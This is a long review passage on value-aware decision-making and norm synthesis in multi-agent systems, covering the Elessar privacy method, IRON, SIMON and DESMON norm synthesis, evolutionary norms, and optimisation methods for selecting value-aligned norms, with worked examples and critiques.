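| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

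Setting k to 1 gives an ordinary weighted sum, which favors sharing the location with everyone. For any k below 0.75, including the largest loss changes the choice to sharing with Grace only. Ajmeri and colleagues connect this to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society improves the position of its worst-off members.

The connection is weaker than it seems, because R is the largest loss on a single value, not the largest total loss to a person. If Elessar shares only with Grace, Frank loses 5 in total: 2 for pleasure, 2 for recognition and 1 for security. If Elessar shares with everyone, Harold loses 4. Minimising the largest total loss to any person would therefore rule out the option that Elessar chooses. Harold's prohibition is a good reason to protect him, but the arithmetic alone does not show that he would be the worst off.

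To test the method, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about their attitudes to privacy. The students chose whether to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody in eight situations, such as attending a graduation, hiking at night and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. The researchers used the answers to create a society of 580 agents, which moved among these places for 2,000 steps in each of three runs. They compared Elessar with agents that followed only their own user's preferences, chose the most restrictive policy anyone preferred, or took a majority vote:

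| Strategy | Average experience | Best individual experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Own user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority vote | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is one divided by the gap between the best and worst experiences over a period. Elessar halved the worst loss without lowering the average. It also had the best worst-case experience and the greatest fairness in societies of mostly cautious, careful or carefree users, although majority voting had a very slightly higher average in the mostly carefree society. The most restrictive policy did worst on average, so protecting privacy at every opportunity served people less well than finding out what they wanted.

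These results measure how well each strategy satisfies utilities that the researchers derived from the survey answers, and Elessar makes its choices using preferences of the same kind. They don't show that people would find the decisions fair. The agents also report everyone's preferences honestly, whereas in the Times Square example Frank could change the outcome by exaggerating the weight he gives to recognition. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents might exploit ethical ones, and suggest sanctions or an equivalent of guilt to address this. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025), a later paper on agents that learn, combines several ethical principles because a single one can give unintuitive results.

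### Labels and trade-offs

The quality of the meal robot's choice depends on its labels, which the designer writes by hand, and a small change to one label can change the choice. When desire is at 50 and the other values are at 100, the robot orders chain pizza. If the designer had set the cost of local pizza at 10 points instead of 20, its total would have fallen from 1,309 to 1,009 and the robot would have ordered it instead. No measurement establishes that 10 points of wealth are worth as much as 10 points of health.

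A language model can supply the numbers instead. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, a household agent that decides what to do without being given a task. It has a weight for each of seven values, adapted from Schwartz's ten. One language-model component proposes subgoals that should produce the greatest weighted gain, and another criticises them. A conventional planner then works out the actions or shows that a subgoal is unreachable.

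Across ten scenarios in a simulated home, ValuePlanner achieved an average value gain of 17.08, against 11.91 for the best of four other methods. Without the critic, it gained 12.42. A language model scored these gains, and when 13 people compared pairs of runs, their judgements correlated strongly with its scores. But ValuePlanner's behaviour reflected its assigned priorities no more closely than that of the other methods, scoring 0.80 against their 0.75 to 0.81. The agent lived alone, so Zhang and colleagues left out the values of power, tradition and universalism, and the experiment did not test conflicts between people.

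Replacing hand-written labels does not solve the problem of trade-offs. ValuePlanner still adds up weighted gains, so enough enjoyment can compensate for any loss of security. The meal robot squares shortfalls, so each further loss to a neglected value counts for more, but no loss is ruled out. It also ignores losses that only reduce a surplus, so if health stands at 110, toast's loss of 10 points adds nothing to the total. This is reasonable for someone who has been eating well, but not for a value such as not injuring people, because past care should not make it acceptable for an agent to cause harm.

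Cranefield and colleagues avoid some hard cases by assuming that conflicting values cannot both be important at once. Elessar's largest-loss term partly protects a value that an option would damage badly, but a high enough k removes that protection. If no benefit should outweigh a harm, the designer can keep that harm out of the sum and apply a strict priority, as Alcaraz does with norms.

### Whether the agent can explain its choice

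One reply to these criticisms is that the numbers in a goal-plan tree can at least be inspected. Cranefield and colleagues hoped that a few stable values could explain many decisions more simply than a separate rule for each. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, presents an algorithm that produces such explanations from the tree. An agent that buys coffee from a shop might report that it had money, that the colleague with a coffee machine was out, and that it preferred good coffee to the kitchen's. The last reason is a "valuing", a statement of preference between the available options.

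In the first study, 109 people ranked five explanations of an agent's behaviour. They preferred the one that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that gave specific valuings, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". In a second study, valuings were the component most strongly associated with a high ranking. People evidently want to hear about preferences, but an explanation they like can still rest on a bad label. A user can learn from it that the agent preferred the shop's coffee, but must still judge whether the agent should have preferred it.

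A complete explanation can also be too long. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) generated answers to questions of the form "why did you do X instead of Y?" The answers leave out whatever X and Y have in common, which reduced six reasons to two in the coffee example. Winikoff then showed 104 people the decisions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none.

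Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. Lower confidence would be a drawback if the system had chosen well, but useful if the explanation had exposed a mistake. The study used trustworthy systems, so it did not test whether explanations help people find bad decisions.

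### Access to the agent

To use Cranefield's method, the designer must have the agent's program, add value labels to its plans and connect it to the solver. This is practical for a company building its own care robot, but not in an open system, where the designer cannot see the agents' plans.

Agents that run on language models need less preparation because the prompt writer can just name a value. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), values in the instructions systematically changed how agents used websites, and agents with the same value behaved more alike than agents with different ones. For example, an agent choosing a café for a user who valued tradition searched for family-owned or long-established places. But such an agent has no goal-plan tree in which a designer could look up what "tradition" means or how much it counts, and its explanations may not reveal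 what determined the choice.

Writing an agent's prompt is a form of access that the operator of a marketplace or a road network does not have to other people's agents. The operator can still use values to decide which norms apply to those agents.

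## Norms generated while the system runs, from 2011

An operator who cannot inspect the internals of other people's agents can still watch what they do and create norms based on what happens. Unlike computing social laws in advance, this on-line synthesis does not require a list of the system's possible states. It can start with no norms, then add, merge and drop them.

Many on-line methods rely on the agents to settle on conventions among themselves. Morales (2015) objects in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built by third parties may be unable to do this. Morales and several co-authors instead use a central program that observes the agents and sends them norms. Between 2011 and 2015 they built five versions: BASE, IRON, SIMON, LION and DESMON.

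### From a collision to a norm

IRON, the Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis machine, first appeared in 2013. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues described it in full in 2015 in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*. The designer gives IRON a test for undesired states, such as collisions, and a vocabulary for what an agent can perceive. In the paper's main example, a car perceives what is to its left, front and right, and can distinguish ambulances, police cars, fire engines, cars and bicycles.

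Suppose the delivery car reaches the junction with an ambulance on its left, another car in front and nothing on its right. The delivery car and the ambulance both go, and at the next tick, or time step, they have collided. IRON then does the following:

1. It picks one of the two vehicles, say the delivery car, and looks up what that vehicle perceived and did one tick earlier.
2. It writes a norm that forbids the same action in the same situation: ⟨{left(ambulance), front(car), right(nil)}, prh(go)⟩, where "nil" means an empty space and "prh" a prohibition.
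3. It sends the norm to all the agents.

IRON also stores the collision so that it can try a similar norm if a similar collision occurs. This is called case-based reasoning.

IRON guesses which vehicle should stop. If it picked the ambulance, the norm would make any vehicle in that position, including an ambulance, stop for a car on its right. This would prevent the collision equally well, so IRON would have no reason to replace the norm, although most people would want the ambulance to go first.

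### Scoring a norm by obedience and disobedience

IRON gives each norm two scores between 0 and 1. Effectiveness depends on what happens when agents obey the norm, and necessity on what happens when they ignore it. At each tick IRON calculates a reward for each score. With the weights that Morales and colleagues used for traffic, the rewards are

effectiveness reward = safe / (safe + 5 × collisions), counting only cars that obeyed

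necessity reward = 2 × collisions / (2 × collisions + safe), counting only cars that did not

Suppose ten cars across a road network obey the norm and one of them still collides. The effectiveness reward is 9 / (9 + 5) = 0.64. If three other cars ignore the norm and two of them collide, the necessity reward is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. IRON then moves each score part of the way towards its reward:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

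Both scores start at 0.5, so with a learning rate α of 0.1 they rise to 0.51 and 0.53.

A norm's necessity score can change only when a car breaks the norm. If every car obeyed, the score would stay at 0.5 and IRON would never detect that the norm was unnecessary.

### Merging norms and splitting them again

A separate norm for every kind of vehicle would soon give agents a long list to check. IRON therefore tries to merge norms that differ in one respect. It works out a range for each score, the average plus or minus the deviation over a recent period, and merges norms only if the bottom of every range is above a threshold. Suppose later collisions have produced norms for police cars and fire engines, and the thresholds are 0.5 for effectiveness and 0.4 for necessity:

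| Vehicle on the left | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 0.6–0.7 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Police car | 0.7–0.8 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Fire engine | 0.8–0.9 | 0.5–0.7 |

All three norms pass, so IRON replaces them with one:

⟨{left(emergency), front(car), right(nil)}, prh(go)⟩

IRON can merge norms too broadly. Suppose it later produces "give way to any vehicle on the left", but cars that ignore this norm for bicycles seldom collide with them. Once the top of the necessity range falls below a lower threshold, IRON splits the norm, keeps the parts about emergency vehicles and cars, and drops the part about bicycles. The necessity score reflects how often violations end in collisions, but not how badly cyclists are hurt.

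### IRON at a simulated junction

Morales and colleagues tested IRON on two crossing roads in a 20 × 20 grid. Three cars entered at every tick, which kept the roads crowded and collisions frequent. Each car broke norms at random, at a rate fixed for the whole run. The vocabulary in this test described the direction of nearby cars instead of their type. It allowed 216 norms, and therefore more than 10⁶⁵ sets of them.

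In one run with a 30% violation rate, the first collision came at tick 13, and the set of norms stopped changing at tick 1,375. By then IRON had tried 41 norms and reduced them to five:

| A car must stop if there is | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A car on the left, heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| A car on the left and one in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| A car in front and one on the right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
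| A car in front, heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| A car in front and one on the right, both heading left | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The norm about a car heading the same way keeps a safe distance between cars. Its necessity is low because the car in front rarely stops, and it survived only because the threshold for dropping a norm was 0.2. Morales and colleagues recommend a higher threshold to designers who want very few norms and can tolerate occasional conflicts. Setting the threshold is as much a judgement about safety as a technical choice, because it determines how rare a crash must be before the system drops the norm that prevents it.

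The experiment consisted of 100 simulations at each violation rate from 10% to 90%. IRON settled on a stable set of norms in every run at rates up to 40%, in at least 90% of runs at rates up to 60%, and in none at rates of 80% or more. BASE, the 2011 version, never settled at rates above 40%. BASE combined effectiveness and necessity in a single score, so an effective norm could survive even if it was unnecessary, and it generalised from a single collision. At moderate violation rates, IRON's sets were up to 70% smaller than BASE's, with an average of 10.5 conditions compared with 36.2.

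IRON's norm set counted as stable if, for 10,000 ticks, the norms stayed the same and collisions occurred only after violations. At a 30% violation rate, cars that obeyed every norm could still collide with cars that did not, but those collisions did not stop the set from counting as stable.

### What the junction tests can establish

The tests show that a program can start with no norms and find a short list that prevents collisions among cars that obey it, even when many other cars don't. The result is less informative about real drivers, who don't break rules at random. Morales and colleagues expect that rational violations would guide the search better than random ones. But if drivers ignored a norm only when the road was clear, violations would seldom end in collisions, and IRON might drop a norm that drivers need when the road is busy.

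IRON also assumes that a conflict is caused by something an agent involved in it did one tick earlier. This works for cars that collide at a junction. In Dell'Anna's example of trucks that crash at the bottom of a steep street, the mistake may have been driving too fast at the top, but IRON would forbid whatever the trucks did just before the crash. The vocabulary must also be small, because the number of possible norms grows exponentially with the number of things an agent can perceive.

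A more basic difficulty is that IRON creates a norm only after a collision and needs further collisions to establish that the norm is necessary. A road authority could not accept this with real cars. It could run IRON in a simulator and apply the resulting norms to real traffic, but the simulator would have to predict how the cars behave, and on-line synthesis is meant for cases where the designer cannot predict this.

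### Fewer norms and fewer restrictions

IRON merges norms only when it has evidence for every case. If no car collides with a fire engine, IRON never creates the norm for fire engines and so never generalises to "give way to emergency vehicles". *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) introduced SIMON (SImple Minimal On-line Norm Synthesis), which merges norms more optimistically. SIMON needs only two successful norms, those for ambulances and police cars, to create the general one. If the general norm then works badly for fire engines, SIMON creates the missing specific norm, records its poor performance and undoes the merger.

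SIMON has a shallow version, which compares only the norms currently in force, and a deep version, which also looks for specific cases inside general norms that it could combine with others. Morales and colleagues ran each program 200 times at the junction, with a 30% violation rate. At the best setting of each version, the results were as follows:

| | IRON | SIMON (shallow) | SIMON (deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
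| Norms in the final set | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Conditions in those norms | 18.3 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Ticks to settle | 6,324 | 7,371 | 7,220 |
| Different final sets in 200 runs | 173 | 111 | 30 |

SIMON's norms were about 2% to 3% more effective than IRON's, though their necessity was 8% lower in the shallow version and 4% lower in the deep one. The deep version reached the same set of norms in 141 of its 200 runs, so an operator could predict fairly well which norms it would produce. The number of different sets IRON produces depends heavily on the test. In its own 100-run experiments at low violation rates, it produced only about 20. Those experiments required the norms to stay unchanged for 10,000 ticks, whereas the comparison with SIMON required only 4,000.

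A short list of norms can still be very restrictive. "Give way to any vehicle on the left" is shorter than a list of particular situations in which to give way, but it forbids more. "Never go" is even shorter and forbids all movement. The SIMON paper equates fewer norms with more freedom for the agents, which is true only if the norms are equally broad.

In 2015 Morales, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues presented LION (LIberal On-line Norm synthesis), which is designed to preserve as much of the agents' freedom as possible while keeping the norms effective and compact. It learns how norms work together. For example, if one norm stops the left-hand car at the junction and another stops the right-hand car, either alone would prevent the collision, so the system can drop one and let that car through.

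### Norms that spread because they pay

IRON scores a norm by the collisions that follow obedience and violation, whether or not obeying it benefits the agent. The evolutionary system that Morales and colleagues published in 2017 makes norms compete on their benefit to agents. When it detects a new kind of conflict, it treats the conflict as a game, like the junction game, and gives each candidate norm to an equal share of the cars. It then observes the rewards the cars receive and calculates each norm's fitness, the payoff an agent can expect from using it, given how common the other norms are. Agents tend to copy whatever works well for others, so the share of agents with a norm changes as follows:

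new share = share + share × (fitness − average fitness)

Suppose half the cars have the norm "no restriction" and the other half have "give way to the right". When two cars meet, each of the four combinations of norms has a probability of 0.25. A car with no restriction scores 1 when it is on the right and the car on the left stops for it, and 0 otherwise, so its fitness is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. A car that gives way to the right scores 0.7 on the left, whichever norm the other car has. On the right, it scores 1 if the other car also gives way to the right, and 0 otherwise. Its fitness is (0.7 + 0.7 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.6.

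The average is 0.425, so the share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50% to about 59% in one step.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all the agents use it, none of them can do better with a different norm. Such norms resemble Tennenholtz's stable social laws, but the designer does not have to know the games or payoffs in advance. A set of norms is stable if each norm in it is stable and all the agents have adopted the set.

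Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations on a 7 × 7 grid, with the rewards of the junction game. The population took an average of 54 rounds of 200 ticks to settle, and the system identified 64 different games. In games where one car had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time. In games where both had to stop, such as when a crash blocked the way, they always learned to stop.

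They were less reliable at keeping their distance from a moving car that might stop. According to the paper's text, they adopted a norm of stopping in 90% of these cases and took the risk in the other 10%. A table reverses the two figures, but the paper's other results agree with the text.

To test stability, the researchers started 100 more simulations with a population that had already adopted one of these sets, and kept adding cars with random alternatives. The original set remained dominant at the end of all 100, although its share of the population sometimes fell when many newcomers arrived at once.

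They also varied the reward for stopping safely, which determines how much cars mind stopping compared with colliding. The reward for going safely stayed at 1 and the reward for colliding at 0:

| Reward for stopping | What the cars learned | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never to give way | None |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | To give way in most games | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | To give way whenever two cars conflict, but not always to keep their distance | Up to 93% |
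| 1 | Always to give way | All |

In the last row, every car stops permanently. A designer who looked only at collisions would choose this outcome, even though it makes the road useless. IRON has some protection against it because a ban on moving would score low on necessity wherever cars could safely ignore it. The evolutionary system relies entirely on the cars' goal of reaching their destinations to prevent it.

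Morales and colleagues suggest that policy makers could use such a system to predict which norms a population will accept. But it cannot produce norms for a goal that the agents do not share, as the first row shows. The researchers propose adding sanctions, which would give cars a reason to avoid collisions even when that is not one of their goals.

### Complaints instead of collisions

A program can easily recognise a collision, but members of an online community may disagree about whether a post is offensive. Mendizabal Borda (2015), in *Automated synthesis of norms in social networks*, argues that IRON and SIMON are unsuitable for such communities because they react to each conflict as it arises. A single complaint may reflect only one person's taste. DESMON instead accumulates complaints and creates a norm only when there are enough to indicate a consensus. It is also quicker than SIMON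 to drop norms that users no longer need. In Morales's more general account, the designer can adjust how much evidence DESMON requires.

The work drew on problems at Fanscup, a company that ran websites for football fans in ten countries. Fanscup had appointed its most active users as moderators, but some did nothing and others enforced their own opinions. Most users never read the rules, which were long and hard to find. Norms based on complaints would at least concern things users object to. Mendizabal Borda also cites Elinor Ostrom's principle that people are more likely to obey rules they have helped to shape. The experiments could not test this because the users were simulated.

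The simulations contained moderate users, who complain about inappropriate content, and spammers, who upload it. Mendizabal Borda wanted a community of mostly moderate users to arrive at a compact set of norms against such content and a community of mostly spammers to have no norms, and expected an evenly divided community to keep adopting and dropping norms. Mendizabal Borda concludes that DESMON captures the majority's opinion.

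This is reasonable for a dispute about which topics belong on a football forum, but it is a poor safeguard for a minority that other users abuse, because the minority may be too small for its complaints to count as a consensus. Lowering the required number of complaints would help, but would also let a small group ban posts it merely dislikes.

DESMON's users can complain about a post but cannot propose a norm. Morris-Martin and De Vos later designed a decentralised framework in which agents ask synthesiser agents to create or revise norms, and no synthesiser needs to observe the whole system.

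### More than one objective

Each of these programs starts from a single kind of undesired event. Morales and colleagues planned to extend IRON to handle traffic flow as well as collisions, and pointed out that the two goals conflict. Cars that stop to avoid collisions slow the traffic, and cars that start moving to clear a jam can cause collisions. IRON's scores cannot be used to decide how much delay is acceptable to prevent a collision.

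Riad and Golpayegani's utility-based norm synthesis model (UNS) handles several objectives at once. Like IRON, it creates norms centrally during the run, using case-based reasoning. Alcaraz describes its utility function as combining the objectives of the system with those of the agents, and this function guides the decision to adopt or reject a proposed norm. An ambulance, for example, may have two objectives, avoiding collisions and reaching the hospital quickly. The norm "Give way to the left" helps it avoid collisions but slows it down, so the ambulance has a reason to reject the norm that a delivery car may not have. In the evolutionary system, by contrast, agents adopt a norm because it has already benefited others.

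Letting an agent reject a norm creates a problem when the norm works only if others follow it too. If the ambulance rejects "give way to the left" while other cars rely on it, they may collide. The result also depends on how the utility function combines the objectives. If it added up gains and losses, small benefits to many cars could outweigh a large loss to the ambulance, unless the operator gave the ambulance's journey more weight.

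Riad's later work treats such priorities as values. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) criticise existing research for aligning norms with only one value at a time and for ignoring differences between agents. They use multi-objective evolutionary algorithms to find the best parameters for a set of norms, so a change that serves one value is also judged by its effect on the others.

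## Selecting norms from a list by the values they support, from 2017

Riad and colleagues tune norms they already have. A regulator may instead have to choose which norms to enact from a long list proposed by a program such as IRON or by people. By November 2017, for example, consultations on the French website Parlement et Citoyens had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law.

*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) formulates this choice as an optimisation problem with values as one of the criteria. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) extends the method and tests how quickly a computer can solve the problem.

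### Which norms can go together

The regulator first describes the candidates as a norm net, which is a set of norms with three relations between pairs of them:

- Generalisation: one norm covers everything that the other covers, and more.
- Exclusivity: the two norms are incompatible.
- Substitutability: the two norms are interchangeable, so one is enough.

The running example is an airport border with five candidate norms:

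| Norm | Generalises | Exclusive with | Interchangeable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing: all passengers may cross | | Registration, form for all | |
| Registration: all must register their passports | | Free crossing | Form for all |
| Form for all: all must fill in a form | Form for locals, form for visitors | Free crossing | Registration |
| Form for locals | | | |
| Form for visitors | | | |

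Any subset of the candidates is a norm system. It is sound if it contains no exclusive pair, no interchangeable pair, and no norm alongside a more general version of itself. The method also rules out enacting every specific version of a norm at once, since a norm for locals and the same norm for visitors, for example, together amount to the general norm for everyone.

By these rules, free crossing and the form for locals make a sound system. But Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues describe free crossing as letting all passengers through without any additional action, and filling in a form is an additional action. The method does not detect this conflict because free crossing is exclusive only with the form for all, and specific norms do not inherit the exclusions of general ones.

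Automatic inheritance would not be a safe fix, because a norm forbidding visitors to fill in the form would conflict with the form norm for everyone but not with the one for locals. Someone therefore has to judge each pair of norms. The 1,411 French proposals make almost a million pairs, although many concern unrelated subjects and could be judged quickly. Serramia and colleagues left the automatic discovery of relations to future work.

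### One yes-or-no variable per norm

To choose a system, the method gives each norm a variable x, which is 1 if the regulator enacts the norm and 0 if not. Each relation then becomes an inequality. For example, x(free crossing) + x(registration) ≤ 1 prevents the regulator from enacting both. Another inequality keeps the total cost of the chosen norms within a budget b. Subject to these limits, a solver maximises

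w₁ × representation + w₂ × (1 − cost / b) + w₃ × value support

where the weights add up to 1 and the method rescales representation and value support. Representation rewards enacting as many of the proposals as possible, on the assumption that all of them are acceptable. In one version, a general norm also counts for the norms it covers, so the form for all counts as three.

The budget affects the result in an unexpected way. Suppose free crossing costs 6, because it causes political trouble with neighbouring countries, while the form for all costs 5 and the form for locals 2. If representation and cost matter equally and values are left out, the scores are:

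| Budget | Form for locals | Form for all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The regulator could afford the form for all in both cases. Doubling the budget changes the choice because the formula measures cost as a share of the budget, so each unit of cost matters less when the budget is larger.

A regulator usually starts with some norms already in force. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues handle this by fixing the variables for these norms at 1. For instance, if passengers must already go through passport control, the solver cannot select free crossing. If the regulator is willing to repeal existing norms, the solver treats them as candidates too.

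### Why the choice is hard in theory and manageable in practice

Serramia and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Their proof works like the one for useful social laws, but starts from the maximum independent set problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. That problem is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked. To turn it into norm selection, they treat each point as a norm and each link as an exclusivity relation. All norms count and cost the same, and the budget covers them all. The largest sound norm system is then the largest independent set.

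The papers call their formulation a linear program. Linear programs are easy to solve when the variables can be fractions, but here each variable must be 0 or 1 because a regulator either enacts a norm or doesn't, and this restriction makes the search hard.

Serramia and colleagues ran a commercial solver on 27,000 randomly generated problems, without values at first. The hardest settings took about 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Problems with more generalisations relative to exclusions were easier to solve, because choosing a general norm eliminates all the norms beneath it.

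Adding values had little effect on solving time. With 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 to 227 seconds when the researchers assigned values to norms at random. It fell to 191 seconds when 80% of the norms supported the least preferred values, since the solver could discard many of them. The solver could therefore easily handle a list as long as the French one. The experiments measured only speed, and because the relations and values were invented, the results cannot show whether the selected norms would be good ones.

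### From an order of values to a score

In the 2018 paper, a value system is a set of values with a partial order. The regulator can rank one value above another, treat them as equal, or leave them incomparable. The regulator also rates how much each norm promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The solver needs numbers, so the method gives each value a score, which is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the scores of the values immediately below it. The random numbers prevent ties, but chance then decides which of two incomparable values counts for more. A regulator who runs the program twice with the same preferences may get different norms.

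At the airport, free crossing promotes free movement, and the other four norms promote safety. Suppose society prefers free movement. The 2017 version uses 1 instead of random numbers, so safety scores 1 and free movement 2, and it counts only the values that a norm promotes. The 2018 version also subtracts the values that a norm demotes, and its example has every norm fully demoting the value that it does not promote. With the same scores for the two values, the totals are:

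| Norms enacted | Promotion only (2017) | Promotion and demotion (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Free crossing | 2 | 1 |
| Free crossing, form for locals | 3 | 0 |
| Registration, form for locals | 2 | −2 |
| Form for all | 1 | −1 |

Both papers report that the best choice is free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors. This is correct for 2017, but under the 2018 scoring free crossing alone should win, because the form cancels its benefit. The published formula is also faulty because it rescales value support by dividing by the total score of all the candidates, which here is −3. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order, so a solver that followed the formula exactly would select registration and one of the narrower forms, the worst result in the table. Dividing by a positive number instead would fix this.

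### Ranking norms instead of adding scores

In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) criticised their earlier method because regulators find it hard to say how far a norm promotes a value, and because adding scores favours values that many norms support. Their *Value-aligned AI* describes the danger as one of "mediocre norms", which do nothing for the most important values but can together outscore a norm that promotes them.

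The new method asks only whether a norm promotes a value, and requires a complete ranking of the values, with ties allowed. It then works in two steps:

1. It ranks the norms. A norm that promotes the top value comes above one that promotes only lower values. The method for this step, lex-cel, comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences.
2. It ranks the norm systems by how many norms they contain from the top class, then by how many from the next class, and so on. An Olympic medal table works in the same way, since one gold beats any number of silvers.

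Ranking every system would be impractical, because even seven norms have 128 subsets. Serramia and colleagues therefore proved that a program with suitable weights gives the same answer. Their new airport example has free crossing and six safety norms: showing an identity card, showing a passport, a security check, and a customs form for all, for foreigners or for locals. Free crossing is now exclusive with all six. If free movement ranks first, the program maximises

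7 × x(free crossing) + the number of safety norms enacted

Free crossing outweighs all six safety norms combined, so it is the only norm selected. Under the promotion-only scoring, a passport check, a security check and a form for everyone would have won by 3 to 2.

Serramia and colleagues report two equally good systems when safety ranks first, each with the security check, the form for all and one of the two identity documents. By their definitions, however, these tie with four more systems in which only foreigners or only locals fill in the form. The method counts norms and the values they promote, so it ranks a form for everyone and a form for foreigners equally unless the regulator adds a value such as equal treatment.

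The number of norms still matters when values are equally important. If free movement and safety tie, the method selects the safety norms because three of them can be adopted together, while free crossing has to be adopted alone. If one value ranks higher, the method prefers a norm that slightly promotes it over any number of norms that greatly promote the next value. Serramia Amoros (2021), in the thesis *Value-aligned norm selection*, extended the method to accept labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion.

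### Judging what a norm commands

All these methods take it as given that a norm promotes a value. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) derive this support from judgements about the action that the norm regulates. For each value, a pair of value judgement functions rates how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and how praiseworthy it is to omit it, from −1 to 1. The two ratings may not both be positive or both be negative. A promotion function then combines them:

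- support for an obligation = (rating of doing − rating of omitting) / 2
- support for a permission = λ × support for the obligation
- support for a prohibition = −(support for the obligation)

The regulator sets λ between 0 and 1, and a low λ makes permissions count for less. Rating omissions separately from actions distinguishes duties from good deeds that nobody has to do. If keeping a promise is rated 1 and breaking it −1, an obligation to keep promises has a support of 1. If giving to charity is rated 1 but not giving is rated 0, an obligation to give has a support of 0.5.

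In the paper's example, agents find litter in their way. Civility ranks above timeliness, so the method gives it a weight of 2, against 1 for timeliness. With λ at 1, the scores are:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up litter in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all the litter they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

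The solver picks the first norm, but this result depends on how the method turns the ranking into weights. If civility had a weight of 1.2, it would still rank above timeliness, but every total would be negative, so the solver would select no norms.

### A test with survey data

Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of attitudes across Europe. They considered whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. The two values were religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion was the share of respondents who called religion important, and the remaining share was the weight of permissiveness. To find how each value judges adoption, the researchers averaged each group's answers on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as others:

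| Country | Weight of religion | Weight of permissiveness | Rating by religion | Rating by permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Albania | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.78 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The method recommended permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know how a society interprets its values as well as how it ranks them.

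The values have very little effect on this calculation. Each rating is a group's average answer and each weight is that group's share of the respondents, so the score is the average answer of all respondents. A regulator could have calculated it without mentioning values. The labels also fit badly, since in Albania "permissiveness" counts against permitting adoption. The recommendation here reflects average opinion, with no separate weight for the couples the norm would affect.

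### Content or outcome

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that Serramia and colleagues encode a norm's support for values "without further justification". Montes and Sierra call this an implicitly deontological view, one that judges a norm by its content. They take a consequentialist view, in which the support has to be measured from the norm's outcomes. They had already taken this approach in their 2021 paper, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, where they adjusted quantities such as tax rates and measured the results in a simulated society.

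The airport example illustrates the objection. The 2018 paper gives the norm requiring everyone to fill in a form the highest possible score for safety, but nobody has checked whether filling in a form makes anyone safer.

Serramia and colleagues call their approach "inherently utilitarian" in 2023, but in *Value-aligned AI* they deny that the quantitative method closely implements consequentialism. The two descriptions are compatible because the method adds up scores as a utilitarian would, but bases those scores on judgements about norms or actions and does not measure consequences.

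The 2023 work answers part of the criticism. Support for a norm now has a stated reason, and the promotion function keeps the scores consistent, so a regulator cannot claim that both requiring and forbidding the same action promote safety. But the ratings of actions are still untested inputs, and some are really predictions. Serramia and colleagues rate kicking litter as uncivil partly because it could spread rubbish or block someone's path, which a simulation could check.

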